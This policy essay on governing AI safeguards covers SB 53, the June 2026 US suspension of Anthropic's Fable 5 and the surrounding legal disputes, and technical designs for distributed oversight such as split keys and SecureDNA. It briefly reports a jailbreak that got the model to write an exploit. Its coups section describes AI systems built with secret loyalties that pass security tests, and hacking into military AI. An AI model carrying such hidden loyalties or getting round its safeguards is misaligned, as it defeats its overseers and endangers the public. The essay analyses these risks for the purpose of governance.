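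SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, ties its definition of catastrophic risk to scale. The risk must be that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
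- a computer attack, or an act such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the model's developer or user

Information that is already public in much the same form doesn't count.

A threshold of fifty casualties is far below the toll of a pandemic, but high enough to exclude nearly all ordinary crime. Legislators who wanted to cover lesser harms would have to change the number publicly. Thresholds can also rise. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a lower damage threshold of $500 million.

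SB 53 does little to limit what providers block, though. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it leaves them free to restrict anything else. Its threshold is also defined by the harm that results, but a classifier has to judge requests before any harm happens, so the provider still has to choose how many harmless requests to block. A law could limit providers by letting them use stored conversations and account reviews only to prevent harm on the scale of that threshold. Out of Control recommends that Congress set clear standards and open procedures for government restrictions too, after the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models came without a public explanation.

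An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide again whether to keep a measure. In the PATRIOT Act, Congress set an expiry date for Section 215, which the government later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, but not for Section 213, which allows secret searches. Congress renewed Section 215 several times, narrowed it in 2015 after Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection, and let it lapse in 2020, while Section 213 is still in force. Public knowledge also mattered, since lawmakers renewed Section 215 without much difficulty until people learned how the government was using it. Expiry dates for safeguards on AI agents would therefore work best alongside published figures on what the safeguards had blocked and why.

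Building a separate system for each purpose would make restrictions more expensive to extend. If a biology classifier, an anti-fraud system and a tool for protecting trade secrets share stored conversations and staff, a provider can extend one to a new subject at little cost. If each has its own data and legal basis, the provider must pay much of *F* again for every new purpose. Separation would also make legitimate safeguards more expensive, and a provider might miss a plot that shows up only when it combines the records. Storing dangerous knowledge in modules that can be deleted from a model would make restrictions even harder to extend, if the method works in full-size models, because covering a new subject would mean training a new model.

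## Governments as gatekeepers of dangerous capabilities

A carve-out is a defined set of capabilities that a provider or government withholds from ordinary users' agents. Even a carve-out that stays narrow can shift power toward the government if it binds only the public. If it covers writing exploits, for example, the army and the intelligence services still have agents that can break into computers, while citizens do not.

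The United States is already roughly in this position. Anthropic's public model refuses to write exploits, but by January 2026 the company's terms for military users allowed offensive computer operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency, America's main electronic spying agency, use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

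States keep many dangerous abilities from their citizens, often without controversy. Hardly anyone thinks that private nuclear weapons would protect people from tyranny, and a government can't use nuclear weapons to identify its anonymous critics. Pathogens are also poor tools for silencing critics, since an epidemic would infect the government's own police. Citizens therefore lose very little power when their AI agents refuse to help make smallpox. On paper, the same rule can bind governments too. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned its members from developing biological weapons since 1975, although the Soviet Union joined it and still ran a secret weapons program, Biopreparat.

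Hacking differs from pathogens because governments use it routinely, sometimes against their own citizens. The Israeli company NSO Group sells its Pegasus spyware to governments for use against criminals and terrorists, but researchers have found it on the phones of journalists and dissidents. The targets need the same skill, because an agent that knows how to break into a phone is better at detecting a break-in. A carve-out for hacking can therefore strengthen the state against its critics. It needs a better justification than a carve-out for pathogens does, but hacking poses less danger of mass death, which would be the best justification.

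### Three weeks in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a few partners the less restricted Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw.

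On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government had given no specific details of its concern. It argued that hardly anyone could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to every company.

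The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's case as told by David Sacks, who said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the same task to weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same exploit.

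Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used one of the other models. Officials may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

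On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless programming requests from ordinary users.

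### Whether an answer is an export

The Commerce Department based its order on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. These rules let it tell a single company, by confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a hosted model counts as an export at all. The argument runs as follows:

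1. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology.
2. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, without ever seeing the model's weights or code. The department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.
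3. The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But people can also sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exempt that version.

The department also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied the ban to every foreigner. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal basis at least plausible, because the controls also cover information needed to develop or use certain restricted items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But that reasoning would more naturally support banning particular answers than the whole model. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote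 access, which they had not traditionally covered.

There was still a serious case for acting quickly. Hoefer contrasts controlling a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools with controlling any model that has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The second approach is much broader and easier to administer, and Hoefer thinks critics dismiss it too readily. Nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of added risk may act too late.

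That argument is strongest for open-weight models. Fable 5 was a hosted model, which Anthropic could withdraw within hours, so the government could wait for somewhat better evidence. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks described, though, even a few days' delay could have helped criminals. A short emergency suspension is easier to defend than one with no published standard and no end date.

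Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objects that the government itself didn't announce the order, that AI companies had no chance to adjust beforehand, and that the order didn't restrict similar models from other companies. Someone who fears concentrated power should worry most about the unequal treatment, because officials who can choose which company to restrict can punish one they dislike. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order.

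Foreign governments also lost access. Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and withdrew it days later. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the withdrawal with a memorandum of 5 June, in which President Trump told the security services to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which American personnel depend. A week after the memorandum, his administration made Anthropic cut off access for America's allies.

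### From voluntary review to permission

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump set up a gentler procedure in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials test models' hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partners get the model. The government also helps choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

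The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if developers decline to join, and that hackers may target the sensitive details the government collects. The benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, even though individuals are more likely to cause mass death with a pathogen than by hacking.

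The NSA has the expertise to judge AI models' hacking ability, but if it uses such models against adversaries, it benefits from any delay in releasing them to others. A delay can also serve the public, as when Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't easily tell which purpose a delay serves because the benchmark is secret.

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not think this arrangement should become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The administration approved a broad launch in early July. It reportedly settled the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them.

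In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that all this amounts to licensing. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but says that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, companies can't treat a request as optional. He imagines a president secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October essay for Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that the framework was still unpublished. It was unclear which models it covered, who had seen it and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

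The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. "Licensing" seems a fair description of GPT-5.6's case, because a company held back a product until officials agreed to its release. Nobody has shown that officials used the process for political favours. Conner's election example is hypothetical, but because the process was secret, the public might not find out if it happened.

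### What Congress could change

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

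They differ in how much officials could demand:

| Proposal | Main difference |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

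The approval requirement in Schiff's bill would give officials the most direct control over releases. They could stop a model by doing nothing, whereas officials who only have the power to block a release must make a decision that others can challenge. Prior approval makes more sense for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, than for hosted ones. The SAFE AI Act would reach further into a company's work by letting officials slow development, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Without binding standards, the FRONTIER Act might give the regulator more room to judge what counts as dangerous.

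Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model if outside testers find its risks unacceptable. He published that proposal two days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, and also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. He would apply these checks whatever legal authority the president used. Otherwise, a president could avoid a carefully written new law by sending another export-control letter.

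### Anthropic and the Department of War

Providers might limit what a state does with AI through conditions in their contracts. Anthropic tried this with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department had been using special Claude models since March 2025, and that July it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human deciding.

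Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its restrictions. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

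Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the department hours later.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the supply chain law. As of 28 August, a narrower case about a different rule was still pending before an appeals court in Washington.

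The ruling is valuable because it protects a company's right to refuse and to criticise the government. But Lin also noted that the department is free to choose another supplier, so a determined government needs only one company that will agree. According to Chatham House, the memorandum of 5 June tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, which makes refusing more expensive.

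Even the two limits Anthropic kept were weak in practice, because they existed only in the contract. The company can't see what the military asks Claude or switch off a model the military has already installed. A provider can monitor a pharmacologist's questions about toxins far more closely than an army's use of the same technology. A customer can ignore a contract more easily than behaviour the developer has trained into the model, which strengthens the case for law-following agents.

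Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the military operates. The objection is reasonable, and it should carry some weight with people who dislike Anthropic's control over the public's agents. But an "all lawful uses" standard protects citizens only as well as the law does. If AI allows kinds of surveillance that legislators never considered, it would be better for Congress to decide whether to forbid them than for Anthropic or the department to do so.

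### Coups with very few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy, if nobody constrains the government. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which would pass security tests and later obey that person. A few senior people could also have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, persuasion or strategy.

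If the law withholds the best hacking ability from everyone outside the government, whoever controls the government's agents has sole access to it, which gives them an advantage over courts, opposition parties and even other parts of the state. 80,000 Hours describes how a group with a large lead in hacking could break into many military AI systems at once, then disable them or use them in a coup. The group might not need much force, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other troops not to intervene.

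Successful coups in mature democracies are extremely rare, and armies may be careful about handing weapons to machines. But if AI systems can replace the people whose help a coup requires, the historical record is weak evidence about future coups and gives no usable estimate of their probability. It is also weak evidence about engineered pandemics. Reserving dangerous capabilities for governments could lower the risk of engineered pandemics while raising the risk of coups.

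Davidson and colleagues propose restrictions on developers and governments as well as on the public. They say AI companies should enforce rules against using their systems to seize power, check the systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. They also say governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three companies supplied an army's systems, a secret loyalty in one company's models would be less likely to give anyone control of the whole army.

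The main weakness is enforcement, because a president who wants to seize power may also control the officials who would carry out the checks. Trump's memorandum illustrates a related difficulty. An army has good reason to stop a supplier from disabling its systems during a war, but the same restriction would keep the supplier from disabling them to stop a coup.

### Why somebody has to keep the skill

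If governments gave up these abilities too, foreign states and criminals with open-weight models would still have them. Defenders also need some of these abilities, and CEPA, a think tank, argues that the June order hurt the people who defend computers against attack. This is a strong reason for some public bodies to have capable agents without the usual restrictions.

Governments can lose control of dangerous capabilities they keep secret, which weakens the case for secrecy. The NSA reportedly knew about a serious flaw in Windows for more than five years and used it for spying. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploit, and the next month attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, after the NSA reportedly warned it, but many organisations had not installed it. If the NSA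 had reported the flaw when it first found it, they would have had years to install a patch. If the FBI was right that an army scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters, government work on biological weapons and defences carries a similar risk.

How much power the government gains from agents that can find software flaws depends partly on what it must do with the flaws they find. Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies find flaws and coordinate patches, and it told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. An agency that uses its agents this way shares the benefit with people whose own agents can't search for flaws, while one that keeps the flaws for spying leaves those people exposed to the agency itself and to anyone who steals its tools.

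## Safeguards that no single body controls

A safeguard can be divided among several bodies so that no single company or government runs all of it. When British police want to search a house, Parliament has already defined the crime, a magistrate decides whether to issue a warrant, and another court can hear a complaint. Safeguards on a hosted agent require similar decisions, but one company usually makes nearly all of them.

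### Six powers, often in one company

The table divides control over a safeguard into six powers and compares a typical AI provider with two arrangements that share the work more widely. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds an outside Oversight Board that can overrule some of the company's decisions about posts. SecureDNA, a free system from a Swiss foundation, screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

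| Power | AI provider | Meta | SecureDNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the forbidden list | Provider | Meta | The foundation |
| Run the filter | Provider | Meta | DNA supplier, key servers and database together |
| See what the filter flags | Provider, or a business customer's own staff | Meta, and the Board in cases it takes | DNA supplier |
| Cut someone off | Provider | Meta | DNA supplier |
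| Hear appeals or grant exceptions | Provider | The Board, in a few cases | The customer's biosafety officer |
| Change the rules | Provider | Meta | The foundation |

These powers are most dangerous in combination. A reviewer who sees flagged conversations but can't change the rules has no way to start flagging political ones, and someone who can change the rules can't find out who has been criticising the president without seeing the conversations.

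Dividing the powers doesn't guarantee that a restriction stays narrow, though. Different bodies controlled Cleanfeed's list and its filter, but a court still extended the system to film piracy. The power to change the rules is therefore probably the most important one to divide.

A simple first step is to bar people from approving their own work. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, in which whoever writes a version of a document can't also approve it for agents to use. The server enforces this rule, so people can't get around it by altering the app on their own computers. An AI provider could apply the same rule to its lists of forbidden subjects, but the writer and the approver would still both work for that provider.

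### Logs and split keys

A tamper-evident log would let outsiders see every change to the rules. It relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text that change completely if anyone alters even one letter of it. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 57 forbids help with making bird flu more contagious. If the provider later rewrites that entry, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 58, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can prove that the history has changed.

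Web browsers already use logs like this to check the certificates that identify genuine websites. In 2015 Google used them to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. But a log contains only what somebody enters in it, so a provider could log its published rules accurately and secretly enforce others. It could also show different versions of the log to different people unless independent observers compare their copies.

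Splitting a key among several people can stop any one of them from changing the rules alone. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is one point on a curve and each holder gets another point. Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is 7 + 2*x* + *x*². Five holders get the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of them can work out the curve and find its value at *x* = 0, which is 7. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve of this kind that fits both their points. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only remainders after division.

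The holders can approve a rule change without reassembling a key. Each can sign the new rule separately, and the computers that run the filter can reject any rule with fewer than three valid signatures.

The number of signatures required is a compromise between speed and safety. Suppose each of five holders has an 80% chance of answering within an hour and a 10% chance of being corrupt, all independently:

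| Signatures needed | Chance of approving an urgent change within an hour | Chance that corrupt holders can approve a change alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five holders looks sensible on these numbers, but the holders may not be independent. If all five live in one country, its government could compel them all, perhaps under a gag order. Holders also make mistakes. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun an election because one of its three trustees lost a key and the system needed all three keys. It required only two for the rerun.

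### Verified filters and anonymous credentials

Signatures achieve little if the provider can run a different filter from the one the holders approved. Secure hardware can help detect this. A chip calculates a hash of the software on the provider's server and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The user's device compares that hash with the one in the public log and refuses to send the request if they differ. Apple has used this approach since 2024 for the servers that handle some of the iPhone's AI requests.

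The user then has to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections on such chips, often by tampering with the machine itself, which a provider has plenty of opportunity to do in its own building. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by proving mathematically that an answer came from the approved filter, and it can keep the filter's parameters secret. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the filter, so it isn't yet practical for a large model.

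Both methods prove only which classifier ran. A classifier can match its published hash and still block the wrong things, so someone also has to test it.

Tiered access makes people identify themselves, a problem that anonymous credentials address. Suppose a national biosafety agency signs a digital statement that a virologist works in an approved laboratory until June 2028. Her device can then prove to a provider that she holds a valid statement without revealing her name. The device can also give each provider a different lasting pseudonym, so a provider could count her requests and cut her off if necessary, but two providers couldn't link their records of her.

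She could still lend her credential to somebody else, or reveal who she is through what she writes. She also stays anonymous only if many other people hold similar credentials. If hers came from a university with only two virologists, the provider could easily guess which one she was.

### How SecureDNA checks an order

SecureDNA is a working system that combines several of these tools. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it is designed to compare DNA orders with a list of hazards while keeping both secret, because orders may contain trade secrets and a complete list of hazards could help an attacker.

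Hashing both and comparing the results would not be enough. The pieces of DNA are so short that someone could hash huge numbers of possible pieces and see which ones matched. A secret key mixed into the hash would prevent this, but either side could use the key to uncover the other's secrets. SecureDNA therefore gives the key to neither side:

1. The DNA supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long, and turns each piece into a number, *M*.
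2. It picks a random number *b* and raises *M* to the power *b*, which disguises the piece.
3. It sends the result to three of five key servers. Each applies its share of the key *k*, and the supplier combines their replies to get *M*^(*bk*).
4. The supplier removes the disguise, leaving *M*^*k*. It has never seen *k*, and the key servers have never seen *M*.
5. It sends *M*^*k* to a database of hazards that have been through the same process. The database looks for a match and answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

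An example with small numbers shows how the supplier can remove the disguise. Let *M* be 4, *b* be 3 and *k* be 5, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The supplier sends 18, the remainder of 4³. The key servers raise 18 to the fifth power and return the remainder, 3. The supplier removes the disguise by raising 3 to the fourth power, which leaves 12, the same result as calculating 4⁵ directly. The fourth power works because the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps here, and 3 × 4 is one more than 11.

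The key servers limit how many pieces a supplier can check in a day, so nobody can uncover the list by guessing repeatedly. The database also signs a dated receipt naming the version of the list it used. The supplier can later use this receipt to show an inspector that it screened an order without revealing the order to SecureDNA.

Scientists who need a listed sequence apply for a permit from their own biosafety officer, who knows their work. A national agency authorizes the officer, and the foundation authorizes the agency. This keeps exceptions separate from the list. The permits aren't anonymous, and when a scientist uses one, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers.

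Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. The system would have denied 0.41% of the sequences, all closely related to a listed hazard. They estimated it would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide, few enough for people to consider every complaint.

This design doesn't transfer directly to conversation filters. SecureDNA looks for exact matches, including matches to variants its developers calculated in advance, but people can ask for the same forbidden help in entirely different words. Classifying a request requires processing its meaning, so keeping the request from the provider depends on secure hardware or much slower kinds of encrypted computing.

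### The foundation behind the split key

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that the system protected the secrecy of orders well but depended heavily on the foundation, which generates the key, issues the certificates at the top of every chain of authority and releases the software. In the version studied, one computer still created the whole key before dividing it, although the design calls for a method that never creates the complete key anywhere. The developers had also not yet built a way to replace the key shares regularly, though they said they could quickly create a new key and rebuild the database. The split key therefore protects against a thief who breaks into two servers, but much less against the foundation itself.

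They also found a flaw that could have let a corrupt server pose as a DNA supplier. The risk was low, and the developers fixed it with about five lines of code. Outsiders could find the flaw because most of SecureDNA's code is public. They could not check the monitoring software that SecureDNA relies on to catch misuse, or the code that generates the list, because both are secret.

Nobody can fully audit a secret list, but partial checks are possible. The foundation could publish a hash of each version, so that it couldn't change the list afterwards without being detected, and independent reviewers with security clearance could read a random sample. If ten entries in a list of 1,000 have nothing to do with pandemics, reviewers who read 200 entries have an 89% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one entry is improper, the chance is 20%. Sampling can therefore expose widespread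 abuse but will usually miss a single entry aimed at one company or researcher.

Keeping the secret part small would help more. SecureDNA's developers told Sherman and colleagues that secrecy wasn't very important for most of the list, because public documents already describe those hazards. Secrecy matters more for newly discovered hazards and for the choice of variants.

### How often overseers refuse

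The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is an example of outside approval for secret work. It usually hears only from the government. Congress passed a law in 2015 to make the court more open, and U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* now gives yearly counts of its decisions. For 2025, the Department of Justice relays these figures:

| Result | Applications | Share |
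| --- | --- | --- |
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The court rarely rejects applications outright, but it changed or cut back more than a third of them, so its review is more than a formality. The department reports just eight modifications, but it counts only final applications for electronic surveillance. A provider that published error rates could also choose a definition that made it look good, so someone else should set the definitions.

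A judge who hears one side also depends on that side's honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. The court's decisions can also take a long time to become public. On 18 March 2025 the court renewed its approval of a large programme that collects foreigners' communications, but the ruling became public only on 12 September, according to ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies.

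Published figures may have more effect on an agency's behaviour. The same programme picks up messages from Americans, and the FBI can search them. Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025) gives 57,094 searches for information about Americans in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. Congress tightened the rules that year, so publication alone doesn't explain the drop. Congress also renewed the power for only two years, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. The White House therefore had to seek another extension in early 2026, just as the FBI told senators in a letter that searches had risen to 7,413 in 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 2026).

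Unlike the court, Meta's Oversight Board hears from the public but can handle very few of the cases. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions. Dawn's *facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but not its advice on Meta's rules. Meta has to respond to that advice within 60 days. By August 2025, published evidence showed that Meta had fully carried out 60 of the Board's 317 recommendations and partly carried out another 47.

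The Board has sometimes loosened a filter that blocked too much. Meta used to remove posts that called people it had designated as dangerous "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". This word led to more removals than any other. The Board spent about a year on its advice, and Meta accepted much of it. The Board then measured a 19.5% rise in widely viewed daily posts that contained the word.

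The Oversight Board has been less effective when Meta moved quickly. Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, and the new rules had been in force for more than three months when the Board responded in April with 17 recommendations (The Star, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). The Board also did not review how Meta disables accounts until its sixth year (Turner, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, 2026), when it raised concerns about due process. For someone who relies on an agent, losing the account would usually matter far more than one refused request.

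Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust it can't revoke, and in 2024 it added $30 million to fund the Board through 2027. The Board still criticizes Meta. In September 2026 it called the company's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reported for Engadget. But Meta can decline to renew the funding. A levy on all AI providers, set by law, would make an overseer's funding harder to cut off.

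The Board's members are mostly prominent experts, and ordinary users have no vote. Facebook let users vote on its policies until 2012. In the last vote, most of the roughly 670,000 people who took part opposed the company's proposed changes, but the result would have been binding only if 30% of Facebook's roughly one billion users had voted. Facebook adopted the changes, which included ending user votes. Paying a few dozen randomly chosen users to study the rules would probably represent people better than a ballot that few people notice.

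Auditors could check who actually holds each power. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body that would read AI companies' answers about who controls them and judge whether those answers are credible. Its members would come from AI safety research, public health, investment, law and an industry that uses AI. The body would not inspect models, so checking a filter would also require technical testers.

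### A design for one biology filter

These tools could be combined into a filter whose sole purpose is to stop hosted agents from helping people make or spread a pathogen that could start a pandemic. The filter would not cover toxins, ordinary crime, hacking or political speech, so a pharmacologist who studies snake venom would never encounter it. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. **Writing the list.** A panel of biologists, biosecurity specialists and randomly chosen users writes the rules. The rules are public except for a short annex on new hazards. Each entry in the annex must belong to a public category and expires after a year unless the panel renews it.
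2. **Testing.** The provider trains a classifier on the rules. An independent laboratory measures how many dangerous requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks, then publishes both rates.
3. **Changing the rules.** Five organisations in different countries hold signing keys, and none of them sits on the panel. A new version needs three signatures and an entry in the public log.
4. **Running the filter.** The provider runs it on secure hardware, and the user's device checks the hash before sending a request. The filter either lets the request through or openly refuses it, naming the rule. A virologist can show an anonymous credential to get past most of the rules.
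5. **Seeing flagged conversations.** The system encrypts refused requests and deletes them after 30 days. If one pseudonym collects 20 refusals, an independent review office may ask a judge for permission to read them. The office and the court each hold half of the key.
6. **Suspending and appealing.** The office can suspend someone's access to biology help but not the rest of their agent. A separate tribunal hears appeals within three days, and its decisions bind both the office and the provider.
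7. **Emergencies.** The provider can block something new by itself for 72 hours if it logs the change immediately. The block then lapses unless three key-holders sign, and the provider can't simply impose it again.
8. **Expiry.** The whole arrangement ends after two years unless legislators renew it.

The tribunal could handle a far larger share of its cases than Meta's Board does. If the filter wrongly refused 10,000 people a month and 5% of them appealed, the 500 appeals would take 1,000 hours at two hours each, or the work of about seven people. A filter that covered every kind of crime could easily produce a hundred times as many appeals, which is a practical reason to keep this one narrow.

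The design would catch less misuse than a provider that searches every conversation. Someone who never triggers the filter leaves no record for the review office, and a plotter who spreads requests over several providers would have a different pseudonym at each. A government could also exploit the 72-hour rule by pressing a provider to block a subject during the three days before an election. The log would expose this, but perhaps not until after the vote.

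Users would still have to trust that:

- the maker of the secure hardware is honest, and the provider hasn't broken into its own machines
- no three key-holders are colluding or obeying the same secret order
- the few people who can read the annex keep it to pandemic pathogens
- the testers chose realistic requests, since nobody can read a classifier's parameters and see everything it will block
- the agencies that issue credentials check people properly and don't turn away qualified critics
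- the developer hasn't trained the model itself to hold back on other subjects, which a perfectly honest filter would not reveal
- the provider keeps the service running, and no government orders it to switch the model off, as the Commerce Department's order effectively did in June 2026
- people who want to start a pandemic can't do as well with an open-weight model, on which none of these checks would operate
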